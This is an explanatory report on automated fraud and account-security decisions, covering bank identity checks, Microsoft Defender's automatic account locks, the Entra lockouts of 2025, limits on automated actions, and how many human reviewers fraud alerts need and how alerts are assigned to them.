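The opposite failure, turning away a genuine customer, seldom reaches the news, but one case did because the customer was the pope. About two months after his election in 2025, Leo XIV called his bank in Chicago, gave his name as Robert Prevost and asked to change his phone number and address. He answered the security questions correctly, but the employee told him he would have to come to the branch in person, which he couldn't do from Rome. He asked whether it would matter if he told her he was Pope Leo, and she hung up. His friend Tom McCarthy, a priest, told the story to a gathering in Illinois. The New York Times reported it in May 2026, and The Irish Times ran the same report as *Could you imagine being known as the woman who hung up* (2026).

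The accounts agree on the refusal but differ on some details. In Mediaite's *Bank Teller Hangs Up on Pope Leo, Thought Call Was a 'Prank'*, the pope's brother John says he was the one who told the employee who she was talking to. McCarthy says another priest with a connection to the bank's president sorted the matter out. None of the reports mentions an AI detector.

The employee was right not to rely on the caller's correct answers. The Co-op's attackers also answered their questions correctly, and a change of phone number is among the most dangerous requests a caller can make. The caller's claim to be the pope was not evidence of his identity. But the bank was wrong to offer only one other route, a branch thousands of miles away, and then end the call with nothing resolved. Most customers couldn't then get help through someone who knows the bank's president.

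Calling the old number might not have helped, since people often ask to change a number because the old one no longer works. The bank could have offered a video call with a passport, or confirmation through an app he was already using. It could also have accepted the request but delayed the change for a few days, and sent notices to the old number, email address and postal address so that the real owner could object. The bank should use more than one address because a thief who has taken the customer's phone may see the notice first.

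### Callers who need a different route

A voice detector may repeatedly flag some callers, such as people who stutter, have certain accents or speak through a synthetic voice. PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Pushes Banks to Rethink ID Verification* (2026) gives the example of an elderly customer flagged for unusual speech patterns, but no figures on how often this happens. Berisha and colleagues argue that no developer can collect enough speech to cover every combination of accent, speaking style, device and phone line, so better training data won't remove the problem.

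A supervisor may repeat the detector's mistake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* cites earlier research in which listeners' preconceptions about accents and noise misled them. Staff therefore shouldn't treat pauses, repetition or slurred words as signs of fraud, or ask the caller to repeat a phrase as a test. Because the bank considers the voice score together with the request, customers with speech impairments already avoid an escalation each time they ask for a balance. For riskier requests, the bank can let them use a confirmed channel to record in advance that staff should ignore the voice score and confirm in writing instead. An attacker could also claim to have a speech impairment, but he would gain little because he would still have to pass the written confirmation.

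That route must not depend on speech. A call back is useless to someone who can't speak on the phone, but an app message, a text conversation or a relay service, in which an operator passes on typed messages, may suit them. A person with a landline and no smartphone needs the call back, and one with neither needs a branch, a posted code or a small device that generates codes. Someone who shares a phone may not want the bank to discuss the request with whoever answers, so staff should ask for the customer by name and give no details until they have confirmed who they are speaking to.

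A code sent by post can take days to arrive. If the customer needs money for food or rent before then, a supervisor could approve a small cash withdrawal with the existing card and PIN, and keep the change of phone number on hold until the letter arrives.

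## Locking workplace accounts during a suspected attack

An intruder who gets into one employee's account can often use it to reach shared files, other computers and eventually the account of an administrator, who controls everyone else's access. Security staff call this lateral movement, and it's the main reason employers let software lock accounts before a person approves the lock.

An intruder may need very little time to do damage. Microsoft describes a 2023 attack in which the attackers tried to encrypt the victim's devices about half an hour after their activity began. Microsoft's software had already cut off the account they were using, so the devices protected by the software were not encrypted. The attackers tried again later that day with other stolen accounts, and the software cut those off too.

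A wrongful lock also tends to do less harm at work than at a bank. An employee who can't log in is still paid, and she can usually call or visit the IT desk. Her employer loses her working time and would also suffer most from a missed attack, so it has a direct reason to balance wrongful locks against missed attacks, whereas a bank can leave most of the harm from a long lock with the customer. Some workplace locks are more harmful, such as one that keeps a nurse from opening a patient's records mid-shift.

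### How Microsoft's automatic locks work

Microsoft's security product Defender has a feature called automatic attack disruption, which first combines signals from devices, accounts, email and online applications. According to Microsoft, the feature acts on the whole incident rather than on a single warning sign. For example, a login from a new country might be an employee on holiday, but an innocent explanation is much less likely if the same account then starts trying to reach dozens of other computers.

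The software then works out which accounts and devices the attacker controls and chooses a response.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the user | All use of the account | The employee's other accounts, if she has any |
| Contain the user | The account's logins, file access and connections on devices that run Defender | The account itself, which stays active |
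| Contain a device | Traffic between that device and protected ones | Other devices |
| Isolate a device | Most of the device's network traffic, for a limited time | Its link to the security team's tools |

Containing a user is a narrower and less thorough measure than disabling the account. It aims to block the attacker's movements while letting normal business communication continue where possible. An employee whose account has been disabled may not get it back just by proving her identity, because the security team also has to make sure that the intruder has gone.

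Microsoft gives a timeline for an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, where an employee had opened a malicious file. Defender raised its first alerts at 09:23:20, decided to isolate the computer 102 seconds later and finished isolating it 128 seconds after the first alerts. No analyst could have read the alert, investigated it and responded much faster. But the employee had opened the file before the first alerts, sometime between 08:30 and 09:22 according to the timeline. Microsoft also chose this case to advertise the feature, so it shows what the software can do when it works well.

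An attack can continue despite a quick response. Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder who had stolen the passwords of several powerful accounts by the second day. Defender acted against five accounts and blocked thousands of login attempts, which slowed the intruder down. But the intruder had also created new accounts on the computers they controlled, and the attack continued.

Microsoft releases each new detector gradually after its log-only trial. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, a customer's administrator can exempt specific users, devices or network addresses, and can choose how much the software may do without approval on each group of devices. Microsoft advises against exemptions because they can make automatic attack disruption less effective against serious attacks. To turn the feature off entirely, a customer has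 to ask Microsoft support.

Microsoft says security teams usually re-enable a disabled account after investigating. In one example, however, 44% of the disabled accounts were still disabled two weeks later. Microsoft infers that nobody needed them and counts their removal as a security benefit. This is plausible, since companies accumulate unused accounts, but some could belong to employees on long leave, who wouldn't have complained within two weeks.

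### What the 99% figure covers

Microsoft puts the precision of its containment decisions at 99% or higher, based on data from real use. It judges which alerts were right by combining machine learning, comparison of signals and the judgement of its own experts. The figure is far above anything in the phone-line examples, but it does not show how many people lose access to their accounts by mistake.

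One reason is that precision is a share. If 1% of decisions are wrong, 10,000 decisions include 100 mistakes and a million include 10,000.

One decision can also affect many accounts. Suppose the software acts on 100 incidents. In 99 of them the attack is real, and it disables the two accounts involved. The other is a false alarm, and it disables 200 accounts. Its precision is 99% when counted by incident, but about half of the 398 accounts it disabled had nothing to do with an attack.

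The other 198 accounts also mostly belong to real employees, who had their passwords stolen and now can't log in. Microsoft would rightly count these as true positives, but the employer still has to get all 398 people back to work. An employer that wants to know how much automatic locking disrupts work should therefore measure the number of people affected and the hours they lose, as well as the share of correct decisions.

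### Why faster action can stop fewer attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared automatic action with human review in a simulated company network that was attacked 73 times. A language model read each alert and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the software immediately isolated the affected account or device if the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alert if the model judged the activity harmless, and sent the rest to a person.

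| | A person reviews every alert | Software acts on the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | 0 | 16, of which 2 hit harmless activity |

The automatic policy was three times as fast but contained only about half as many attacks. The model misclassified some attacks as harmless activity, and nobody looked at those alerts after the software closed them. The median of 8.9 minutes covers only the 17 attacks that the policy contained.

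Canale's example of a wrongful action is an engineer whom the software isolated during an incident. Engineers do unusual things in an emergency, so a detector of unusual behaviour may well lock out the people trying to fix the problem. A stricter version that required 95% confidence took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrong on average, so the error rate fell only from about 13% to 9%.

The simulation lets the model both lock accounts and close alerts, but an employer could separate these powers. If each automatic action dealt with one alert, the model must have closed about 54 alerts a day (76 − 16 − 6). An employer could let the model lock accounts immediately but have people read those 54 alerts. This would probably contain about as many attacks as full review, and some of them much sooner, though Canale didn't test this version. It would also give up most of the saving in staff time,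 because about three-quarters of that saving came from the closed alerts.

These numbers depend on the simulator, including its assumptions about how quickly people respond, so they don't predict what would happen at a real company. But in the 2023 attack, the attempt to encrypt devices began after about half an hour, so a reviewer who took 28.7 minutes to respond would have arrived just as it started.

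### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing workplace accounts, rates how likely it is that someone has stolen a user's login details. Organisations can set it to block users with a high rating. In April 2025, it blocked legitimate users at many organisations at about the same time.

On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that it had been storing some users' refresh tokens in an internal log. A refresh token keeps a user signed in without a new password check, so a thief might be able to use one. Microsoft corrected the logging and began cancelling the tokens as a precaution.

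Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes what happened next at one affected organisation. An unfamiliar app called MACE Credential Revocation appeared in its Entra system at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday and cancelled the writer's tokens at 05:01. Entra listed the account as having leaked credentials, and the writer could no longer sign in to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. The service health dashboard, where Microsoft reports faults to administrators, showed no problem with Entra.

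Administrators elsewhere were getting the same warnings and discussed them on Reddit. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, some of the flagged users logged in without passwords, so a password leak was unlikely to be the cause. Administrators suspected the new app, which they took for a faulty tool that searched for stolen passwords. Customers who asked Microsoft got conflicting answers. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that one was told about a regional outage, although there was no record of one.

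Microsoft later explained that it had generated the warnings by accident while cancelling the tokens. It had no sign that anyone had misused them.

The two explanations are compatible. Microsoft said it had cancelled tokens, and the app did the same, so it was probably the tool Microsoft used for the clean-up, although Microsoft's statement doesn't name it. If so, the administrators had found the right app but misunderstood its purpose, since no search had turned up their users' passwords. Microsoft dated the warnings to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, a day later than the audit log. The log is better evidence for that one account, but there may have been a second wave on Sunday.

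Administrators could restore access by marking a user as safe, and resetting the password also worked. Petri recommended checking when Entra had last updated each user's risk rating, to avoid clearing an account that had a different and possibly genuine warning.

In this case the false warning came from a maintenance job, not from an AI model misjudging someone's behaviour. Rules that were sensible for ordinary warnings then locked accounts in response.

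### Limiting the damage from a mass error

A cap on the number of locks per hour would limit the damage from this kind of failure. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees rarely needs more than three locks in a day and sets the cap at ten an hour. If bad data then causes the software to flag 2,000 employees, it locks ten accounts and calls a person. At £150 of lost work per employee, the cap reduces the loss from £300,000 to £1,500, as long as the person recognises the error.

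The cap can also leave compromised accounts open. If an intruder has taken over 40 accounts, 30 of them stay open until someone responds. An intruder could also use up the cap by deliberately setting off ten locks on unimportant accounts. Once the cap is reached, the software should therefore switch to a milder response, such as ending the user's sessions and asking for a step-up check, and administrators' accounts should have a separate cap.

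A sudden burst of alerts is also a reason to doubt the detector. Suppose a fault that flags thousands of people happens once every two years, and a genuine attack on that many accounts happens once every twenty years. Then a burst has a 1 in 11 chance of being an attack. The company can't ignore the burst, because an attack of that size could ruin the business, but a step-up check for everyone would be far less disruptive than locking 2,000 accounts.

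Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe a hypothetical case in which maintenance leaves a company's clocks slightly wrong. The login codes on employees' phones depend on the time, so they stop working. The security software mistakes the failed logins for an attack with stolen passwords and cancels everyone's credentials. It has no information about the maintenance and no limit on the number of accounts it can affect, and staff hear about the action only afterwards. Kang and colleagues propose that the software stop acting alone whenever it detects a clock problem or ongoing maintenance. They would also require both the security supervisor and the person in charge of the identity system to approve any mass cancellation.

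Releasing a new rule in stages can also reveal a mistake before it affects many people. An employer could run the rule in log-only mode, then let it lock accounts for 1% of staff over a full working day before extending it. The Entra incident suggests applying the same caution to anything that can change a risk rating, including clean-up jobs. If Microsoft had started by cancelling the tokens of a few hundred users, the false warnings would probably have appeared in that group first.

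Someone also has to be able to log in and reverse the locks, so a company should keep one or two emergency administrator accounts that the software can't lock. Defender allows such exemptions. The company should keep few of these accounts because they are especially valuable to an intruder. Nobody should use them for daily work, their login keys should be stored offline, and every login should alert several people. The software should still be able to lock the accounts that administrators use every day.

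The company should also practise reversing the locks. Re-enabling 2,000 accounts while leaving three stolen ones locked is much harder than re-enabling one by hand, and it requires the software to record the reason for each lock. Kang and colleagues would time the restoration in rehearsals and withdraw the software's permission to act if a rehearsal failed or took too long. Automatic expiry gives some extra protection. The isolation at QNET, for example, would have ended by itself even if everyone had forgotten about it.

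### Attackers who trigger locks on purpose

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes how an attacker could deliberately provoke security software into locking out a company's own staff. Enriquez built a test network with 18 accounts and simulated an attack across several of them. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Microsoft Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the administrator's, and nobody could get into the network's central directory.

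High precision offers little protection here, because disabling an account that behaves as if an intruder controls it could count as a true positive. The harm comes from disabling every account at once, which a cap on the number of accounts disabled or a protected emergency account would have prevented.

The test was small, and an attacker would already need to be inside the network. A large company with several administrators and sensible exemptions would probably do better. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that turning the feature off materially increases risk and that customers should make targeted exemptions instead. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, considers such tools most important for companies with few security staff. Those companies may also be the least likely to configure the tools well, and Ullrich warned that attackers can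 use a badly configured one to lock out administrators and delay the response.

Even when automatic locks work, they can confuse security analysts. Enriquez describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise their own software was doing this, so they thought the attacker was spreading through the network and called in the company's security leaders. Defender marks such incidents with a tag and a yellow banner, but only an analyst looking at that screen will see them. It would be safer to also send the on-call team a message listing what the software has locked and why.

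### Slowing logins instead of locking accounts

Outsiders can cause lockouts too, if a company locks accounts after a few wrong passwords. If the limit is five, a simple program can quickly make the 25,000 failed logins needed to lock out all 5,000 employees.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, allow organisations a much higher limit of up to 100 failed attempts in a row. After that, the organisation must disable the password or code generator involved, and the user has to register it again. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in. With five guesses the chance would be 1 in 200,000, but honest users would lock themselves out far more often.

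NIST also suggests making the user wait longer after each failed login, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. If the wait doubles each time until it reaches an hour, an attacker needs almost four days to make 100 attempts. By then the real owner has probably logged in, after which NIST recommends disregarding the earlier failures.

The owner might also have to wait if she tries to log in during the attack. To avoid this, the company can follow another of NIST's suggestions and consider the user's usual location, network address and browser. The long wait can then apply to unfamiliar devices, while the owner logs in normally from her own laptop. A test that blocks automated programs would help too.

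A company that locks accounts can keep the lock short. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, a copy of a separate NIST security requirement, notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because attackers could otherwise use them to keep people out of their accounts. It also lists delaying the next login as an alternative to locking the account.

Waiting times only help against password guessing. An intruder who has stolen the right password, or talked the help desk into resetting it, gets in on the first attempt. The company then has to rely on detecting what the intruder does next and locking the account if necessary.

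### Agreeing in advance what the software may do

If there is no time to ask a person during an attack, the company can decide beforehand what its software may do. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions that a named person has authorised the software to take alone, with limits on each. Any other action has to wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the software may not take it.

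For Ghanem, the most important test is whether the company can undo the action quickly enough. Ghanem also considers how much harm a mistake would do, how little time there is, whether an independent check is available and whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind the decision. Temporarily blocking a network address would usually qualify, but isolating an important server would qualify only if the company had tested restoring it automatically.

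Reversibility is a good test, but it depends on how many accounts the software disables. An administrator can re-enable one account in a minute. If the software disables every account, including all the administrators', restoring access may be very hard. In both cases, the lost working hours can't be recovered.

Kang and colleagues add that the limits should change with the circumstances. Strong signs of ransomware, which encrypts a company's files for money, could temporarily allow the software to isolate a server that is normally off limits. During maintenance, it might only be allowed to give advice. Neither proposal has evidence from real companies behind it, but both are specific enough for an employer to adapt. For workplace accounts, the limits could look like this:

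| Action | May the software act alone? |
|---|---|
| End a user's sessions and ask for a step-up check | Yes |
| Contain one user on protected devices | Yes, with automatic expiry |
| Disable one ordinary account | Yes, up to the hourly cap, with a prompt review |
| Disable an administrator's account | Yes, if another administrator can still log in |
| Disable a whole department or cancel everyone's credentials | No, two people must approve |
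| Disable an emergency account | Never |
| Close an alert about a powerful account | No, a person must read it |
| Change any of these limits | Never |

The rule in the last row protects all the others, because an intruder who could get the software to raise its own cap or add an account to the exempt list would not need to avoid detection. Ghanem therefore reserves such changes for people. The company should also require a second person to confirm them, because the request may come from an intruder using an administrator's account.

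## Deciding which alerts people review and how many reviewers are needed

Requiring a person to read each alert works only if someone has time to do it. The detector in the phone-line example raised about 2,000 alerts per 100,000 calls. If the bank receives 100,000 calls a day and an analyst needs six minutes per alert, reviewing each day's alerts takes about 200 hours. That would occupy about 25 analysts for full eight-hour shifts.

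### The staffing calculation

The general formula is:

analysts on duty = alerts per day × minutes per alert ÷ (minutes in a shift × share of the shift spent reviewing)

If analysts spend 80% of their shift on reviews, the bank needs about 31 of them on duty every day. The other 20% covers breaks, training and busy hours. If each analyst works five days in seven and is away for six weeks a year, the bank has to employ about 49.

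Only 95 of the alerts are real attacks, so the bank spends about two hours of analysts' time per real attack. That is cheap if a missed attack costs £2,000. If reviews cost too much relative to the losses they prevent, the bank can raise the threshold for review or shorten the reviews. Cutting either the number of alerts or the minutes per alert by a tenth means the bank needs about three fewer analysts.

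The spare 20% is useful in busy hours. Suppose the 2,000 alerts normally arrive at 250 an hour over an eight-hour day, but a surge in fraud brings 400 an hour for two hours.

| Analysts | Alerts reviewed per hour | Backlog after the wave | Wait for the newest alert | Working hours to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 310 | 180 | 35 minutes | 3 |
| 26 | 260 | 280 | 65 minutes | 28 |

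Both teams can handle an ordinary day, but the smaller one needs more than three working days to recover from two bad hours.

A permanent shortage of analysts is worse. If 2,000 alerts arrive each day and twenty analysts can review only 1,600, the backlog grows by 400 a day when there is no deadline. After five days, a new alert waits ten working hours. With a deadline, the backlog stops growing because about one alert in five expires before anyone decides it. If analysts always take the oldest case first, the cases they review have already waited almost until the deadline, so honest customers face nearly the maximum delay even when someone reviews their payment.

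### A simulated review team in Brazil

Zeimarani and colleagues built the PixSim simulator partly to study what happens when a review team is too small. In PixSim, the payer's bank can let a payment through, refuse it or hold it for an analyst. If no analyst has decided by the time limit, the payment goes through. Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* limits holds to 30 minutes from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on business days and 60 minutes at all other times. PixSim simplifies this to one limit for day and another for night.

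The simulation covers 1.08 million accounts, which make about 36 million payments in 30 days. The standard team has six analysts and enough alerts to keep five of them busy. When the researchers spread the analysts' hours evenly over day and night, 52% of alerts expired. When they scheduled the same total hours to match when alerts arrive, 2% expired, and the share of victims' money lost for good fell from 27% to 12%. Matching shifts to alerts is probably the cheapest improvement a bank can make, since it needs no new staff or better detector.

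Those figures are for a fixed rule, which holds payments that score above one threshold and refuses those above a second, higher threshold, however long the queue is. Zeimarani and colleagues compared it with an adaptive rule that raises the threshold for a hold as the queue grows.

| Analysts | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, adaptive rule | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, adaptive rule |
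|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34% | 32% |

Each figure is an average of ten runs, so the first row differs slightly from the 12% above, which comes from twenty runs. With no intervention, victims lost 78% of the money.

The fixed rule performs better when the team is large enough, because it refuses the most suspicious payments without using any of the analysts' time. Halving the team removes that advantage, but the simulation doesn't show that the adaptive rule then becomes the better choice. Over twenty runs with three analysts, the two rules differed by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The adaptive rule looked better with four analysts, but ten fresh runs didn't confirm this.

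The adaptive rule also never refuses a payment without a review, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adjusting the threshold. A bank could refuse the highest-scoring payments automatically and adjust the threshold for holds to the review queue, but Zeimarani and colleagues did not test this combination. Automatic refusal also needs a good detector. With the weakest detector in the study, the fixed rule refused about 423,000 legitimate payments, and the total cost was almost eight times the money that victims stood to lose.

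Under the fixed rule, 59% of alerts expired, which is more than the shortage of analysts alone would explain. Four analysts can do 80% of the work of five, so the shortage alone might cause about 20% to expire. Uneven arrivals may account for part of the gap. Another likely cause is that the simulated analysts take the oldest case first. In a long queue, the oldest case has only a few minutes left, so it may well expire during the review, wasting the analyst's work. A real team could avoid this by skipping cases it can't finish in time.

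### How much depends on the reviewers' accuracy

Zeimarani and colleagues had no public data on how fast or accurate fraud analysts are, so they assumed that analysts take a median of six minutes per case and wrongly refuse 3% of the honest payments they review. They also assumed that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they see, but only 60% of frauds with swapped QR codes, 55% of scams in which a fraudster persuades the victim to pay, and 50% of refund scams. These differences are plausible, because a stolen account leaves traces such as an unfamiliar device, while a scam victim authorises the payment themselves.

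These assumptions matter as much as the number of staff. With the simulator's mix of frauds, its analysts would stop about 61% of the frauds they review. Changing shifts to cut expiry from 52% to 2% would then raise the share of held frauds they stop from 29% to 60%. If real analysts caught only 30% of the frauds they reviewed, the same change would raise that share from 14% to 29%, and hiring more analysts couldn't raise it above 30%.

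A bank that counted only wrongful refusals would conclude that halving its team from six analysts to three had improved the service. With six analysts, the fixed rule led to 404 wrongful refusals in 20 days, and the analysts' 3% error rate accounted for 361 of them. With three analysts, the total fell to 127 because fewer cases reached a person.

The loss figures are optimistic because every bank in the simulation uses the same rule and can also catch stolen money as thieves pass it on. A review team can also become too small if fraud increases, even if nobody leaves. When Zeimarani and colleagues multiplied the fraud rate by five and changed nothing else, between 37% and 59% of victims' money was lost under every rule they tried.

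### Which alerts to review first

Sorting alerts by score is simple, but it ignores how much money is at stake and how long a review takes. Suppose three alerts are waiting:

| Alert | Chance of an attack | Loss if it is one | Average loss at stake | Review time | Loss at stake per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | £2,000 | £100 | 6 minutes | £17 |
| B | 30% | £200 | £60 | 6 minutes | £10 |
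| C | 10% | £3,000 | £300 | 30 minutes | £10 |

An analyst with limited time should start with A, even though B has the highest score and C has the most at stake. The bank can refine the last column by multiplying each value by the share of that type of attack that reviewers catch. This would move account takeovers ahead of scams of the same size.

Company security teams have the same problem. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) compared several signals for ranking alerts on eight alert collections. Three signals reduced the number of false alerts analysts would have to read: different types of alert occurring close together, many alerts accumulating in one place, and high severity. Ranking alerts by the rarity or regularity of their type did no better than chance. For a bank, this supports the earlier advice to escalate when a new phone number and a new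 recipient occur together, and suggests that a merely unusual payment can wait.

Microsoft Defender offers an incident queue ranked by a model. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) reports that working analysts kept this order in 97.4% of sessions and opened the details of 5.8% more incidents than when the queue was sorted by severity. Neither figure shows that they caught more attacks, because people seldom change a default order and can open an incident without deciding it correctly.

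A bank can get better evidence by assigning analysts to different queues at random. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) did this with 167 outside security analysts, who each sorted 25 reported emails. One group saw the emails in random order. A second saw them sorted by an AI agent's verdicts, which were shown with short explanations. A third saw the agent's order but didn't know an AI was involved. This design separates the effect of the agent's order from the effect of seeing its verdicts and explanations. The second group also had to check emails the agent had classified as harmless. In normal use, the product closes those emails itself, so no analyst would notice an attack among them.

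*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes letting software decide cases alone only in score ranges where recent random audits support it, and leaving all other cases to analysts. A bank whose audits are out of date would then need more reviewers, so it would have to include the audits in its staffing plan.

### Sending each case to whoever is more likely to be right

Research on learning to defer takes into account that analysts are good at different kinds of cases. For each case, the software estimates how likely it and each reviewer are to be right, then assigns the decision to whichever is most likely to be right. Sending people every case the software is unsure about would waste their time on cases that are just as hard for them.

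Being right as often as possible is a poor goal when attacks are rare. On the phone line, letting every flagged caller through would be right 95.5% of the time. A reviewer who catches 80% of the attackers and wrongly locks out 5% of the honest callers would be right only 94.3% of the time. But if a missed attack costs £2,000 and a wrongful lock £300, her decisions would cost an average of £32 per alert, compared with £90 for letting everyone through.

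The method by Alves and colleagues, called DeCCaF, takes these costs into account and has three parts:

1. A risk model estimates the probability that a case is fraud.
2. A second model estimates the probability that a given reviewer will decide a given case correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one reviewer's decision per case, which is all that most banks have.
3. An assignment program distributes a whole batch of cases among the reviewers and the risk model, without exceeding anyone's workload.

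Both models are trained to give more weight to more harmful errors. The third part is useful because, when each reviewer has time for only one case, the best reviewer for that case may be needed more on another.

| | Priya is right | Tom is right |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

If the program gives case 1 to Priya because she is the best at it, Tom gets case 2, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.80.

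Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. DeCCaF divided the applications flagged by a detector among nine reviewers and the risk model. Across six scenarios with different alert volumes and error costs, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. This seems to be relative to an earlier method that fills the best reviewer's capacity before moving to the next, since the published costs are about 13% below those of random assignment. DeCCaF was significantly better than the earlier method in five scenarios. In the sixth, where wrongly refusing an applicant cost very little, it did no better than random assignment.

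The nine reviewers were simulated, and their design favours the method. Each reviewer's errors follow a formula based on the details of the application, so a model can learn them. The researchers also made sure that every reviewer did better on average than rejecting all flagged applications would. A real analyst may be tired, new to the job or inconsistent in ways that no model predicts.

Researchers often use simulation here because there is very little suitable data on real reviewers. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) looked for public data with decisions by several identifiable people and found only two suitable collections, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and one of 1,471 tweets. Their data set, *FiFAR*, contains decisions by 50 synthetic fraud analysts. Some follow the detector's score too readily, and others are more likely to reject older applicants. The data set also includes absences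 and daily limits, so researchers can test an assignment method under 300 sets of conditions.

Few tests have involved real people, and those have looked at other tasks. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used labels that people had given to small pictures. The researchers pooled the labels into three groups, treated each group as one expert and added noise. Their method beat a simpler rule that consulted a random expert whenever the software's confidence was below 50%. This shows that the idea can work with human errors, but labelling pictures is very different from questioning a frightened customer before a deadline. In security, the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists methods for choosing alerts under limited staff that researchers had tried only in simulation.

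*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when reviewers are scarce, the cost of sending them an alert depends on how busy they are. Six minutes of an idle analyst's time costs a few pounds. When the queue is full, spending those six minutes on one alert may leave another to expire, so the bank should send a new alert only if reviewing it would save more than reviewing the one it displaces.

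If the program gives the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, she will make more mistakes than her colleagues, and her appraisal may be unfairly worse as a result. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging them on those. The program could also use the results to detect changes in analysts' skills.

### When nobody reviews an alert in time

Even a well-staffed team will miss some deadlines, so the bank has to decide in advance what happens to a payment when its alert expires.

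| Default | If the payment is fraud | If the payment is honest | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The thief gets the money | It arrives late | The victim, or a bank that has to reimburse the victim |
| Keep holding | The money stays where it is | The delay continues | The customer, more each day |
| Refuse | The thief gets nothing | The customer has to try again and may miss a deadline | The customer |

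PixSim releases the money, and Zeimarani and colleagues say the regulation requires this. However, the English text of the Central Bank of Brazil's *Resolution BCB 1* (2020), the main Pix regulation, requires the payer's bank to reject a payment if authorising it takes longer than the maximum time or if there is a reasonable suspicion of fraud. A bank might approve an unreviewed payment just before the deadline, but these provisions do not require it to do so.

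Refusing payments when their alerts expire would shift the harm from a badly planned rota onto honest customers. The analysts' 361 wrongful refusals were 3% of the honest payments they reviewed, so they reviewed about 12,000 honest payments in 20 days. If half of these expired and the bank refused them, about 6,000 honest payments would fail. The bank would also block the frauds among the expired alerts, so the fixed rule might keep its advantage even with a small team.

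In Brazil, a bank that holds a payment must tell the payer and offer to cancel it. Banco Central do Brasil's *Requisitos mínimos para a experiência do usuário* (2025) includes a sample message in which the bank says it needs another 30 minutes and asks whether the payer wants to cancel. Each cancellation also shortens the review queue. The receiving bank must end its 72-hour block on incoming money early if it finds no evidence of fraud.

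Where the law allows a choice, the bank can apply the earlier threshold formula to expired alerts. The threshold for refusing was 2.4% in the instant-transfer example, but it rises to 17% if the payment is urgent and a refusal would cost an honest payer £400. A single default for all expired alerts would therefore be wrong for many of them.

Each default can also be abused in a different way. If the bank releases payments that aren't reviewed in time, a thief can set off hundreds of small alerts to hide the real theft, or steal when few analysts are working. If the bank refuses those payments, it can save money on staff while honest customers' payments fail. If it holds the money indefinitely, it has little reason to hurry, though the UK's four-day limit rules out indefinite holds on outgoing payments.

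A locked account needs its own default for when a review is late, because the lock stays in force if nobody acts. When the review deadline passes, the bank could restore card purchases, bill payments and access to wages, and require an extra identity check before any payment to a new recipient. It should also refer the case to someone more senior.

Whichever default applies, the bank should record the alert as expired, not cleared. Otherwise its data will show that an analyst approved a payment nobody looked at, and the bank may later train the detector on that payment as an example of honest behaviour.

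## Making human review an independent check

An analyst who decides an alert well before the deadline still adds nothing if she only agrees with the software. The example voice detector wrongly flags 1,998 genuine callers in every 100,000 calls. Suppose the bank locks an account only after an analyst agrees that the call was an attack, and that she mistakes 5% of genuine callers for attackers when she investigates properly. If she investigates every alert, about 100 genuine customers lose access to their accounts. If she investigates one alert in five and approves the rest unchecked, about 1,620 lose access, even though a person has still approved every lock.

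### When overruling the software helps

Having reviewers disagree with the software more often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the software proposes 100 locks, of which 70 would stop attackers and 30 would lock out honest customers. A missed attack costs £2,000 and a wrongful lock £300, as before.

| What the analyst does | Honest customers released | Attackers released | Effect on total cost |
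|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every lock | 0 | 0 | None |
| Releases one account in five at random | 6 | 14 | £26,200 worse |
| Releases accounts only on good evidence | 20 | 1 | £4,000 better |

At these costs, locking an account is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 13%, so the analyst reduces the total cost only if more than 87% of her releases are correct.

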